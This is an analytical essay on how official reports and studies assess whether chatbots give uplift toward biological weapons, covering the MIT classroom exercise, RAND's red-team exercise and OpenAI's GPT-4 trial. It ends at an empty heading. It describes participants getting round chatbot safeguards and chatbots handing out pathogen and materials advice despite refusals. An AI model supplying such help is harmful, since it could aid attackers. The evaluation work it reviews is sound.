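# How the International AI Safety Report and Government Assessments Describe the Evidence on AI and Biological Weapons

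## What uplift means and who writes the official reports

Biological weapons are microorganisms or toxins released deliberately to cause disease, death or incapacity. Since 2023, several official bodies have assessed whether artificial intelligence makes them easier to develop. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the main series, the *International AI Safety Report*, and about 30 countries advise on it. The UK government published a discussion paper in October 2023. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, runs its own tests on AI models. United States agencies have produced separate assessments.

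The official reports all address whether an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon more than a search engine does. Much of the relevant science has long been public, so a chatbot's ability to explain it proves little. Sandbrink (2023), a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, called it an open question in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* whether chatbots taught such material better than search engines did. They might, because a chatbot can combine many sources, pitch the answer at a beginner and raise points the beginner did not know to ask about. In an early demonstration, students with no scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and came away with information relevant to planning an attack. But as Sandbrink pointed out, nobody gave a second group the same exercise with only the internet, so it is unclear how much of that information the students could have found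 with a search engine.

### Uplift, baselines and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with a stated baseline, usually internet access alone. An uplift study is a controlled comparison of people working with and without the system.

In a hypothetical study, ten volunteers attempt a laboratory exercise with the internet, and ten attempt it with the internet and a chatbot. One person in the first group finishes, and three in the second. A researcher could accurately report an uplift of 20 percentage points, a threefold uplift, or no statistically significant effect, because a gap at least that wide would occur by chance more than half the time even if the chatbot were useless. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full edition of the series, notes that real uplift studies have also had small groups.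 The phrase "no significant uplift" in an official text therefore needs care, because a small study can miss a large effect.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the size of the groups. A new model might help people a great deal compared with the internet and not at all compared with last year's model. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond what existing tools and sources already make possible, and Bengio and colleagues count existing AI models among those tools in their glossary. By that definition, each new release could carry almost no marginal risk even if the total effect of AI since 2022 was large. The usual baseline, a volunteer who has the internet but no AI, also represents fewer people every year. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people who use general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots) at almost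 a billion.

Uplift is only one factor in risk, which depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. An uplift study measures how well people do a task, but not how many people would want to attempt a real attack or how much damage they would do if they succeeded.

It also matters whom the system helps. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes novices as typically people with a bachelor's degree or less in a relevant discipline, and experts as people with a PhD or more. Some studies instead recruit novices from the general public, some reserve "expert" for people with decades of experience, and some define neither word. A summary that mentions "novices" may therefore not make clear whether the researchers tested for help that anyone could use or help that only a biology graduate could use. Sandbrink similarly separates the risk that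 chatbots could put existing capabilities within reach of more people from the risk that biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules or organisms, could extend what skilled people are able to do.

Laws and treaties keep researchers from running the most direct experiment, so they use proxy tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria or synthesising a medicine, which are harmless but need skills similar to those of a dangerous task. How informative the results are depends on how closely the proxy resembles the real task. If the proxy is easier, failure is much more informative than success, because people who cannot manage the easy version are unlikely to manage the hard one.

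### Three kinds of evidence

Making and using a biological weapon involves planning, acquisition, design, laboratory work, production at scale and release. State programmes with money and trained staff have failed at the later stages, so someone who gets help with one stage may still fail at the next. Most of the published evidence concerns the early stages.

Knowledge tests are the most common kind. The tester puts questions to a model and compares its answers with those of specialists. In one test that Bengio and colleagues cite in the 2026 report, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The score is striking because people normally learn troubleshooting by working in a laboratory. Testers can repeat such a test on every new model, which makes it a good way to follow change over time. But no novice takes part, so the score does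 not measure uplift, which is the difference between what people can do with the model and without it. A beginner might describe the fault wrongly or fail to recognise a bad answer. A low score is more informative than a high one, provided that the testers drew out the best the model could do, because a model cannot pass on knowledge it lacks.

Some of what laboratory workers know, called tacit knowledge, is hard to test in this way. Sandbrink distinguishes between kinds of tacit knowledge. One is muscle memory, such as how to handle a pipette, and a chatbot probably does little for that. Another consists of small adjustments that nobody wrote down but that an experienced colleague could explain. A chatbot might help with these, and the 94% result suggests that it already has some of this knowledge. How much weight to give the remaining barrier is disputed. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue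 in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge and on inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security.

Another kind of evidence comes from experts grading written plans. OpenAI ran such a test on its model o1, and Bengio cites the result in the 2025 report. Graders rated the model's plans above those of people with a PhD 72% of the time; equally good plans would have scored near 50%. Writing a plan is a harder test than answering a single question, because it covers more ground and requires some judgement about what matters. But Bengio cautions that a novice with a well-formulated plan could not necessarily carry it out, since that takes materials, expertise and skilled physical work. Like the virology test, the o1 test compared a model with experts, and OpenAI did not assess how useful the model was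 to novices. Other researchers have used graded plans to measure uplift, by comparing people who had a model with people who had only the internet. The earlier studies of this type that Bengio cites found no significant improvement.

Hands-on laboratory trials come closest to answering the question the reports address. People carry out a harmless procedure, some with an AI system and some without, and researchers record who completes it. Only these trials include contaminated samples, misread instructions, and beginners who give up halfway. But they are expensive, the groups tend to be small, and the model tested is old by the time the results are out. The harmless procedure is also still a proxy for a dangerous one. For a long time the official reports had no such trials to cite. In January 2025 Bengio noted that nobody had publicly released an evaluation of how well novices do laboratory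 work under a language model's instruction. The 2026 report could add only that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, had jointly funded a study of real-world uplift among novices and had not yet reported the results.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* contains no experiments of its own, by design. Countries at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, agreed to support a report on the state of the science. Under the UK government's statement of 2 November 2023, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks*, the report would summarise the best existing research, produce no new material, and inform policy without making policy or regulatory recommendations. The UK commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner, as chair and undertook to provide a secretariat.

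So far Bengio and the writers have delivered an interim report in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second full report in February 2026, with shorter updates in between, the first in October 2025. Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change inspired the reports and that over 70 people contributed to the interim one. The number of contributors rose to 96 for the 2025 report and to over 100 for the 2026 report.

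Contributors to the International AI Safety Report have different roles, which affects how much weight its statements deserve. A writing group drafts the text. For the 2026 report, the group had more than 30 members, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Senior advisers, most of them academics, comment on drafts, as does an Expert Advisory Panel. Some 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominate one member of the panel. The July 2025 panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice included a US nominee, but the list in the 2026 report, which has 29 countries, does not.

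Under the drafting rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair, Bengio, decides the scope, picks the writing group and settles the content, "including wording in the final version". The panel must meet at least twice for each report and sees a near-final draft. If its members cannot agree, the chair decides, and those who still object may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The writers must also state where experts agree and explain where and why they do not. Sources must be of high quality but need not be peer-reviewed. This greatly affects the biological sections, because many of their results come from system cards, the documents AI companies publish alongside their new models. An asterisk in the reference list marks work that an AI company published or that its staff mostly wrote. OpenAI's test of o1 has an asterisk,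 but the virology troubleshooting test does not.

Nominating a panel member does not commit a government to the text. Both full editions carry a disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of the governments that supported it (the 2026 wording is "does not necessarily represent"), and the 2026 report describes the panel's contribution as technical feedback only. It is therefore always wrong to write that "thirty countries concluded" something. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a web page that introduces the 2025 report, overstates the writers' independence when it says there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are among the reviewers, several panel members work for governments, and the same page says the writers considered all the feedback and included it where needed. The reports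 say more accurately that the writers had full discretion, meaning that outsiders could comment but not dictate the content.

AISI tests models for dangerous capabilities and also hosts the report's secretariat. For the 2026 report, it shares the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. Under the rules, the secretariat collates the panel's comments, coordinates the edits and advises the chair on making the text suitable for a policy audience, but it has no vote on the substance.

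The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, gave the project a mixed early review. It judged that the project had accomplished a great deal in a short time, but with a narrow scope, a limited set of stakeholders and a short initial mandate. The UK has since agreed to provide the secretariat until the report has a long-term international home.

The writers stop adding evidence some weeks before publication. The cutoff was 5 December 2024 for the 2025 report and the start of December 2025 for the 2026 report. This affects every biological finding, because the "current" systems in each report are those of the previous year. OpenAI announced early results for o3 between the 2025 report's cutoff and its publication, and Bengio had to add a chair's note warning that AI had gained capabilities since the writing finished.

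### One finding, several wordings

The same finding can appear in four or five places. Each section of the report opens with a short bulleted list called Key Information, followed by body text that covers the studies. An executive summary condenses all the sections, a page of key findings or key developments comes before it, and press releases condense the report again. The shorter versions leave out qualifications and sometimes change the strength of the claim.

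The 2025 report describes the 72% result for o1 differently in different sections. In the body text, Bengio gives the figure, names the model and adds that OpenAI did not assess its usefulness for novices. The Key Information omits the figure and says that the models' instructions "surpass plans written by experts with a PhD", but adds that their practical utility for novices remains uncertain. In the executive summary, a system "sometimes performed better than human experts with access to the internet". "Surpass" is stronger than the 72% figure, since graders did not prefer the model's plan in more than a quarter of the comparisons, while "sometimes" is weaker, since it would also fit a system that won one time in five. The key findings at the front leave out the experiment and mention only that a company had raised its assessment of biological risk from "low" to "medium".

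The wording also varies within the 2026 report. According to its Key Information, developers could not exclude that their models might "meaningfully assist novices" in creating biological weapons. The executive summary makes much the same statement but omits "meaningfully", which matters because almost any reference book assists a novice a little.

Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), which is press material, describes Bengio as leading "a team of 96 international experts nominated by 30 countries", the UN, the EU and the OECD. According to the 2025 report itself, those countries and organisations nominated only the 33-member advisory panel. Under the drafting rules, Bengio appointed the writers and the senior advisers.

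## The UK discussion paper of October 2023

The UK government published its discussion paper on AI risk, *Frontier AI*, on 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, to inform the talks there. It covers frontier AI, the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models. Eight outside experts, including Bengio, reviewed the text. In its introduction, *Frontier AI* acknowledges that some experts think some of the risks are overstated, and explains that it concentrates on evidence for risks. The government presented the paper as neither its own policy nor the view of the reviewers.

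The discussion paper covers biological and chemical weapons together in about a page, under the heading "Dual Use Science risks". When that page was written, no one had published a controlled experiment on the subject.

### The claims and their sources

According to the discussion paper, experts disagree about "the magnitude of risk" that AI advances will pose for biosecurity. It reports that models could already give users tailored scientific knowledge and laboratory instructions, might explain how to acquire biological and chemical materials, and had some ability to design and troubleshoot experiments. Web search, specialist software and laboratory robots extended these abilities. General-purpose models could also operate biological AI tools, making them usable by more people. Developers often release those tools as open source, which makes safeguards hard to apply.

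These passages describe what models can do but don't compare them with a search engine. The comparison comes later, in a part on projected capabilities, where the paper says it "remains unclear" whether frontier systems add anything to existing tools such as web search, because studies "do not yet control for this". This placement is odd, since the sentence is about systems and studies that already existed. Anyone who read only the part on current capabilities would have seen a list of worrying abilities without the most important qualification.

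The discussion paper concludes that the impact of current systems on biological and chemical security is "still limited", that near-future systems could change this, and that significant barriers remain for novel laboratory work. "Still limited" does not follow from "remains unclear", because without a controlled study nobody knew whether chatbots helped at all or, if they did, whether the help was small. The paper cites nothing for the judgement. One possible defence is that better information changes the overall risk very little if an attacker would fail in the laboratory anyway. That argument depends on the later barriers staying in place, and the paper itself expects AI and laboratory automation to lower some of them.

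The paper's claims about misuse rely mainly on two works. *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews that its authors carried out for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise, the early demonstration that had no comparison group using only the internet.

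| Claim in the UK passage | Source cited | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree about the size of the risk | Carter and colleagues | Expert interviews |
| Models give tailored knowledge and laboratory instructions | Carter and colleagues | Expert interviews |
| Systems may explain how to acquire materials | Soice and colleagues | One classroom exercise |
| Models can help to design and troubleshoot experiments | Carter and colleagues | Expert interviews |
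| Software tools and robots extend these abilities | Two studies of AI in chemistry | Demonstrations |
| Unclear whether models add anything to web search | None | Absence of controlled studies |
| Impact of current systems is still limited | None | None given |
| Significant barriers remain for novel laboratory work | Carter and colleagues | Expert interviews |

### Where "almost certainly" came from

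The biological passage is part of a longer chapter on misuse, which opens much more confidently. The chapter's first sentence says only that frontier AI "may help" bad actors to carry out cyberattacks, run disinformation campaigns and design biological or chemical weapons, but the second says that it "will almost certainly continue to lower the barriers to entry" for less sophisticated actors. On the UK government's probability scale, "almost certain" means 95% to 100%. A few paragraphs later, the paper leaves open whether chatbots are more useful than a search engine, but a hurried reader could conclude from the opening that the government was at least 95% sure that chatbots were making biological weapons easier to build.

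The footnote to the confident sentence cites a companion assessment, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which contains almost the same sentence. The Annex B version is about generative AI, meaning any system that creates new content, including image generators and voice cloning as well as chatbots. It also ends with a clause that the main paper lacks, about actors "seeking to conduct previously unattainable attacks".

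Annex B covers attacks of every kind and ranks digital ones, such as hacking, fraud and impersonation, as the most likely and the most harmful up to 2025. Near-certainty is easy to accept for fraud, since a fraudster can now imitate a stranger's voice. The main paper discusses the most advanced general-purpose models instead, and does not specify what the barriers are to. Readers have to infer this from the previous sentence, which mentions biological weapons.

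Annex B mentions biological weapons in only one entry in its list of significant risks, "Weapon instruction", which also covers chemical and radiological weapons. According to the entry, violent groups and individuals outside governments can use generative AI to assemble knowledge about physical attacks, and AI companies' safeguards vary in effectiveness. The entry adds that other barriers will persist, such as acquiring components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge, but that these have been falling and generative AI "could accelerate this trend".

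Annex B does use that phrase in a paragraph on terrorism, where it states that dependence on physical supply chains "will almost certainly remain an impediment" to using generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks. The main paper omits this reassuring judgement, though it includes an alarming one that Annex B made with the same level of confidence. Its passage on biology mentions supply chains only to say that current AI systems pose risks in particular where biological and chemical supply chains already have vulnerabilities. The two statements about supply chains are compatible, since a supply chain can hinder most attackers and still have gaps.

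Annex B also gives a "realistic possibility" (40% to 50% on its scale) that generative AI would speed up the development of biotechnology and some other fields by 2025. It forecasts that any resulting increase in risk would come later.

Outsiders cannot tell how much evidence lay behind Annex B. It has no footnotes, only a general statement that it draws on research, intelligence assessments, expert insights and open sources. The UK government's press release announcing the papers, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, also mentioned the intelligence assessments. The entry on weapons may rest on secret reporting or on general knowledge.

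On the same day, the UK government published another companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), which presents scenarios for 2030. In one, developers release highly capable open-source systems late in the decade, and intelligence services start to notice terrorist groups trying to make biological weapons with them. The paper states that its scenarios are not predictions, and it deliberately leaves out any future that is largely benign, so the scenario is not evidence that such an attempt is likely.

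### What the interviews could support

The discussion paper cites the NTI report in six of the passage's sixteen footnotes, each time as "forthcoming", so readers could not check those citations on the day the paper came out. NTI launched the report at an event on the margins of the summit, according to NTI's *Report Launch*.

Carter and colleagues interviewed more than 30 people with expertise in AI, biosecurity, bioscience, biotechnology or the governance of new technologies. Interviews are good evidence that experts disagree, so the first claim in the UK passage is well supported. They are weaker evidence of how much a chatbot can help a beginner, which the experts could only estimate.

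The UK discussion paper uses the report by Carter and colleagues selectively. The passage mentions the disagreement they found about the level of risk and about which tools posed the most, but leaves out the broad agreement they also found that AI would enable a wide range of people to engineer biology, and would therefore probably pose some risk.

The discussion paper also omits several reasons for doubt that Carter and colleagues raised. They warned that language models can invent false information convincingly, and that people with little expertise would struggle to notice. They expected models to be most accurate on methods already well described in the literature, and thought current models were unlikely to produce unpublished designs for toxins or pathogens. The discussion paper cites invented answers as a reason why current models give only limited help to cyberattackers. It does not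 mention the problem in its passage on biology, where a beginner would find mistakes harder to spot than a programmer whose code fails to run.

The UK paper also changed the NTI report's wording on barriers. The NTI report says that someone with little expertise who learned about dangerous pathogens from a chatbot would still need funding, infrastructure, materials and tacit knowledge of laboratory work. The UK paper says that barriers remain for "novel" laboratory work, which could suggest that repeating known work is easy, a claim the NTI report does not make.

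The interviews pointed to a different risk from biological AI tools, which might one day produce designs more harmful than anything found in nature. But using these tools took some expertise in 2023, and it was very uncertain if or when they could reliably design anything as complex as a pathogen. Even a good design would need laboratory work to make. The UK passage includes the tools' abilities and how hard they are to safeguard, but not the need for expertise or laboratory testing.

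### The classroom exercise at MIT

The discussion paper says "studies have shown" that AI systems may explain how to acquire materials, and it cites one source, a paper by Soice and colleagues. They ran an exercise in a course called Safeguarding the Future at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate-level training in science sat out. Each group had an hour and one computer to question chatbots, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open models. GPT-4 accepted only 25 questions. The groups asked how someone might cause a pandemic and reported what they had learned, and Soice and colleagues based their paper on those reports.

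The chatbots named four viruses that scientists consider pandemic threats, outlined how laboratories produce such viruses, and offered advice on materials and outside services. They occasionally refused to answer, but the refusals did not stop any group. Soice and colleagues concluded that as soon as scientists credibly identified an agent that could cause a pandemic, language models would make it widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

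The researchers' own account supports a weaker claim. They conceded that chatbots could not yet guide non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic, which they attributed mainly to the small number of suitable agents that were publicly known. The chatbots also overlooked an essential requirement for one of the four viruses, a mistake a beginner would not catch. No one tested the chatbots' advice in a laboratory.

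In their methods section, Soice and colleagues call the study a "qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments", meaning that they did not fix their questions and measures in advance. The students had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics, so they may have known better than most beginners what to ask. They could also use search engines on their own devices throughout. Because Soice and colleagues had no detailed records of the conversations, nobody can say how much of each group's information came from the chatbots.

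The UK paper makes the narrow claim that chatbots may give advice on acquiring materials, and one example of a chatbot doing so is enough to support it. However, the exercise concerned viruses, and the paper extends the claim to chemical materials. The exercise also cannot show that the advice was complete, or better than what a search would have produced. The drafters evidently understood this, because they give the missing comparison as their reason for writing "remains unclear".

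### The critics and the replies

The most detailed criticism came from a pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn (2023), in *Propaganda or Science*. The essay criticises a Centre for the Governance of AI policy paper on whether developers should release powerful models openly, not the UK paper. But the two papers share much of their evidence, including the MIT exercise, Sandbrink's article and the two chemistry studies.

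1a3orn set two tests for any claim that language models add to the danger of biological weapons. A model must provide information that people could not easily get elsewhere, and the lack of that information must be a significant obstacle to making a weapon. Physics textbooks, for example, explain how atomic bombs work, yet few people can build one because refined uranium is hard to get. If lack of knowledge were only a thousandth of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a model that taught people perfectly would remove only that thousandth.

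According to 1a3orn, the MIT exercise fails the first test because it neither includes nor discusses a comparison with web search. After a handful of Google searches, the blogger judged that even a non-expert could easily find most of the alarming material. This check was informal, and someone who has read the paper already knows what to look for, while a beginner does not. The searches show that the information was online, but not that the students would have found it within an hour.

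The UK discussion paper cites chemistry studies to show that models can do more with specialist tools and robots. In one of these studies, as 1a3orn notes, human experts had devised 17 tools for the model to use. Anyone able to assemble such a system probably does not need the model's help with chemistry. The studies are therefore evidence that models may save skilled people time, but they provide very little evidence about novices.

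Soice's co-author Kevin Esvelt and others at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also conducted a follow-up study, which again had no internet-only group. Participants with some training in biology questioned two versions of an open model and found some but not all of the information on the researchers' checklist. The researchers defended the design, arguing that language models matter because they make information quicker and easier to understand, even if it is available elsewhere. 1a3orn replied that if nobody had invented effective web search until 2020, the same argument would have counted against search engines, and few people would think that reason enough to ban them.

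The thought experiment is a good objection to a ban, but it does not rule out an effect of convenience. Someone who would give up after a week of confusing papers might persist with a patient tutor. An uplift study could measure such an effect, but the follow-up was not an uplift study.

In the discussion of *Propaganda or Science*, people from the criticised side conceded a good deal. A SecureBio employee agreed that none of the papers showed that current language models increased the risk, and wanted the follow-up study repeated with a group that had no model. One of the study's own researchers accepted some of the criticism. Others thought the essay went too far. The policy paper explicitly did not claim that existing models were too dangerous to release, and one commenter rejected the suggestion that the field rested on groundless footnotes. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention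 to the difference between current and future models, but maintained that the policy paper itself switched between the two.

The essay also noted that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had supported SecureBio, Sandbrink and the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn suspected that it might have wanted papers that could be cited in support of restricting open models. A commenter who had worked for a year and a half at an organisation with the same funder replied that they could recall only one project the funder had asked for. The funding matters less than the design, because a study without a comparison group could not have shown that chatbots added nothing, whoever funded it.

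One reply is harder to assess. The SecureBio employee said that biosecurity researchers often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, so outsiders see only part of what convinced them. 1a3orn accepted this, but argued that anyone who wants new laws based on secret information must be exceptionally careful with the evidence they do publish, and should invite critics to work with them. Annex B poses the same difficulty because it is based partly on intelligence that readers cannot examine.

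1a3orn rated the statements from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as the best evidence in the policy paper. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of Anthropic's models. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could speed up a bad actor compared with the internet alone, and that this effect was probably small at the time but growing fairly fast. That answers the question the UK paper called unclear. But Anthropic did not publish the data, so outsiders could not tell how it had made the comparison, or whether its experts had tried the same task with only a search engine.

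### "Slightly easier": the summit summary of 1 November

The wording changed a week after the discussion paper, on the first day of the summit, when François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, chaired a roundtable on the misuse of frontier AI. The roundtable summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) states that GPT-4 and equivalent systems "make it slightly easier" for less sophisticated bad actors to carry out attacks, including cyberattacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons. It adds that these risks will grow as models become more capable and more widely available.

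The sentence containing "slightly" makes a stronger claim than "remains unclear" because it implies that uplift exists and is small, though it doesn't specify the baseline. It is compatible with the "almost certainly" sentence, since one can be almost certain of a slight effect. It conflicts with the passage on biology, which described it as unclear whether there was any effect.

No new evidence explains the change, and the summary cites none. The NTI report became public around the time of the summit, but it relied on interviews, which could not provide the missing comparison. SecureBio's follow-up study, which its researchers revised on the day of the roundtable, could not provide it either.

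A more likely explanation is that the sentence covers several kinds of attack at once. In the October paper, the UK government described the uplift that current models gave cyberattackers as limited, which implies that there was some. "Slightly easier" fairly describes that uplift. The roundtable summary put cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same sentence, so the finding for cyberattacks appeared to apply to both. The wording also resembles Anthropic's "small today", and AI companies attended the summit, but the summary does not attribute the statement to anyone.

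The UK government published the summary as chair of the summit and said that it was not a policy document, as it had said of the October paper. Neither text committed the government to a view on whether chatbots help people make biological weapons, so the two texts do not show that it changed its mind.

### Later versions of the page

According to its update log, the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023) has changed once since publication, when the government added a report on AI scenarios for 2030 as a further annex on 28 April 2025. The passage on biology matches, word for word, the October 2023 PDF, which is titled *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). Annex B is also dated April 2025 online, but its statements on barriers, supply chains and weapon instruction are identical to those in its PDF, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*.

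Quoting the web page can mislead readers, because it carries a 2025 date but still includes the statement that studies "do not yet control" for web search, although the first controlled trials were available in time for the interim report of May 2024. Its footnotes also still list the NTI report as forthcoming.

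## The interim report of May 2024: no clear current threat

In January 2024 RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI each published a study comparing AI with web search, evidence the UK drafters had lacked. The interim edition of the international series, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2024), followed four months later. Its assessment of biological risk is the most reassuring in the series. According to its Key Information section, general-purpose AI systems for biological uses "do not present a clear current threat", while future threats are hard to assess and rule out.

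The statement that there is no clear current threat could mean that the threat is small or that nobody has looked hard enough. The next sentence of the Key Information bases it on the few available studies, which "do not provide clear evidence" that current systems help malicious actors obtain pathogens better than the internet does. The interim report thus goes from a lack of clear evidence to a lack of clear threat, which is a stronger claim.

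The report's wording is more careful elsewhere. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) also publishes the text as a web page, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024), whose executive summary finds "no strong evidence" that current systems pose this risk. The body text concludes that the help AI gives beyond existing resources "remains unclear", the same words as in the UK paper. Of these versions, the body text's wording fits the studies best.

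### Information, hands-on skill and the ceiling

The section on biology distinguishes wider access from a higher ceiling of capability, much as Sandbrink had. A higher ceiling could mean more harmful versions of known threats or, eventually, new ones. The section then divides access into information and hands-on expertise.

The interim report accepted that advanced models can supply scientific knowledge and step-by-step protocols, and can help with failed experiments. But much of this was already easy to find, and few studies had measured whether a model added anything. The report called the evidence from those studies "mixed".

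The later stages of an attack have historically required specialised, hands-on laboratory skill. Models had some ability to design and troubleshoot experiments, and researchers had connected them to laboratory robots. No study had tested whether they helped people with practical laboratory work, so "unclear" here means untested. Experts agreed that models able to interpret images and video would be better at troubleshooting in real time, but this was also untested. Brent and McKelvey doubt that the need for practical skill gives much protection, and point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemical syntheses needed to build a bomb.

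The passage on the ceiling is mostly about biological AI tools, which the interim report calls "narrow" tools. They could already redesign existing proteins and generate new ones. Like the UK paper, the interim report notes that they are hard to safeguard, but it also mentions the need for expertise and laboratory testing, which the UK paper left out. It does not say how far the tools had raised the ceiling.

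It is also unclear whether the verdict covers these tools, and the studies behind it tested only chatbots. The introduction counts a system as general-purpose if it can do many tasks within one field, such as structural biology, and a later chapter lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as an example. A protein design tool might therefore be "narrow" in one chapter and general-purpose in another.

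The interim report gives no verdict on chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons because there was too little scientific work to assess them. The earlier UK paper was less strict and applied its "still limited" judgement to chemical as well as biological security. The interim report does cite some chemistry research, including a tool that can generate plausible new toxic molecules, so the lack of a verdict on chemical weapons shouldn't be taken as reassurance.

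### RAND's red-team exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which researchers played the part of attackers. It used four fictional scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company, and 12 teams of three. Ideally, each team had a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone who knew language models well. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot, either LLM A or LLM B. Mouton and colleagues assigned these tools at random and withheld the chatbots' names so that nobody would draw conclusions about a particular product.

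The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan but did not carry it out. Four biology experts and four security experts then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), met for two days to discuss the scores, and scored again. The overall "viability" score was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores, which is the square root of their product. A lopsided plan therefore scored lower than a balanced one with the same average. For example, scores of 3 and 3 give 3, but 5 and 1 give only 2.2.

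| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 64% of the time. Teams using LLM A scored slightly higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams using LLM B scored somewhat lower (p = 0.25).

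Each score in the table belongs to a single team, so a gap between two scores reflects both the effect of the chatbot and the differences between two teams of three people. The differences between teams probably had the larger effect. In scenario 4, the only one in which both chatbot teams scored higher, the internet-only team had spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise.

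The chat logs show another possible reason for the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most teams using it went back to ordinary searching. LLM B was more forthcoming, but its users lost time checking its answers. Mouton and colleagues tested the chatbots only with their safeguards in place, so they did not measure how much the models would help without them.

The study also included three extra teams in scenario 3. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. They had a chatbot, but their plans scored lowest and third-lowest of all 15. No similar team worked with the internet alone, so it is unknown whether the chatbot helped them. The third team was skilled at getting around safeguards and had the highest score of all, 5.24. However, only four judges scored its plan, and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores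 by more than half a point on average. A drop of that size would have put the team behind the best ordinary team. According to the logs, it succeeded mainly by reading the academic literature carefully.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of the models available in summer 2023. Given their own caveats, that conclusion seems too firm. They had enough teams to detect a difference of about one point, but not one of 0.22 points, and they wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". No team, with or without a chatbot, produced a plan that the judges rated satisfactory. That may be because attacks are hard to plan, or because the participants were not much like real attackers, in which case the exercise could have failed to detect that a chatbot was useful.

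RAND's press release went further, stating that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might be an overstatement because the exercise had tested only planning.

### OpenAI's trial with GPT-4

OpenAI tested people working alone in a trial it reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned 25 biologists and 25 students to use only the internet, and the rest to use both the internet and GPT-4.

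Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to release. Each concerned a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a single method. Participants had a five-hour session and typically needed about three hours. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard the participants found it.

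Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI warned that these gains in completeness might partly reflect answer length, since GPT-4 tends to write long answers while people who search the web do not note down everything they find. OpenAI found no sign that GPT-4 made the answers more innovative, saved time or made the tasks feel easier.

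The experts gained more than the students, but the trial can't show that this was because they already knew the subject, since the two groups used different models. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its safeguards. By one rough count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had planned, with a median age of 25. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups.

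The trial tested only access to information, not physical work. The marking was strict, and anyone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the answer. Walsh points out that someone who made an early mistake but got everything else right could score much like someone who had found nothing useful.

### Did the correction hide a real effect?

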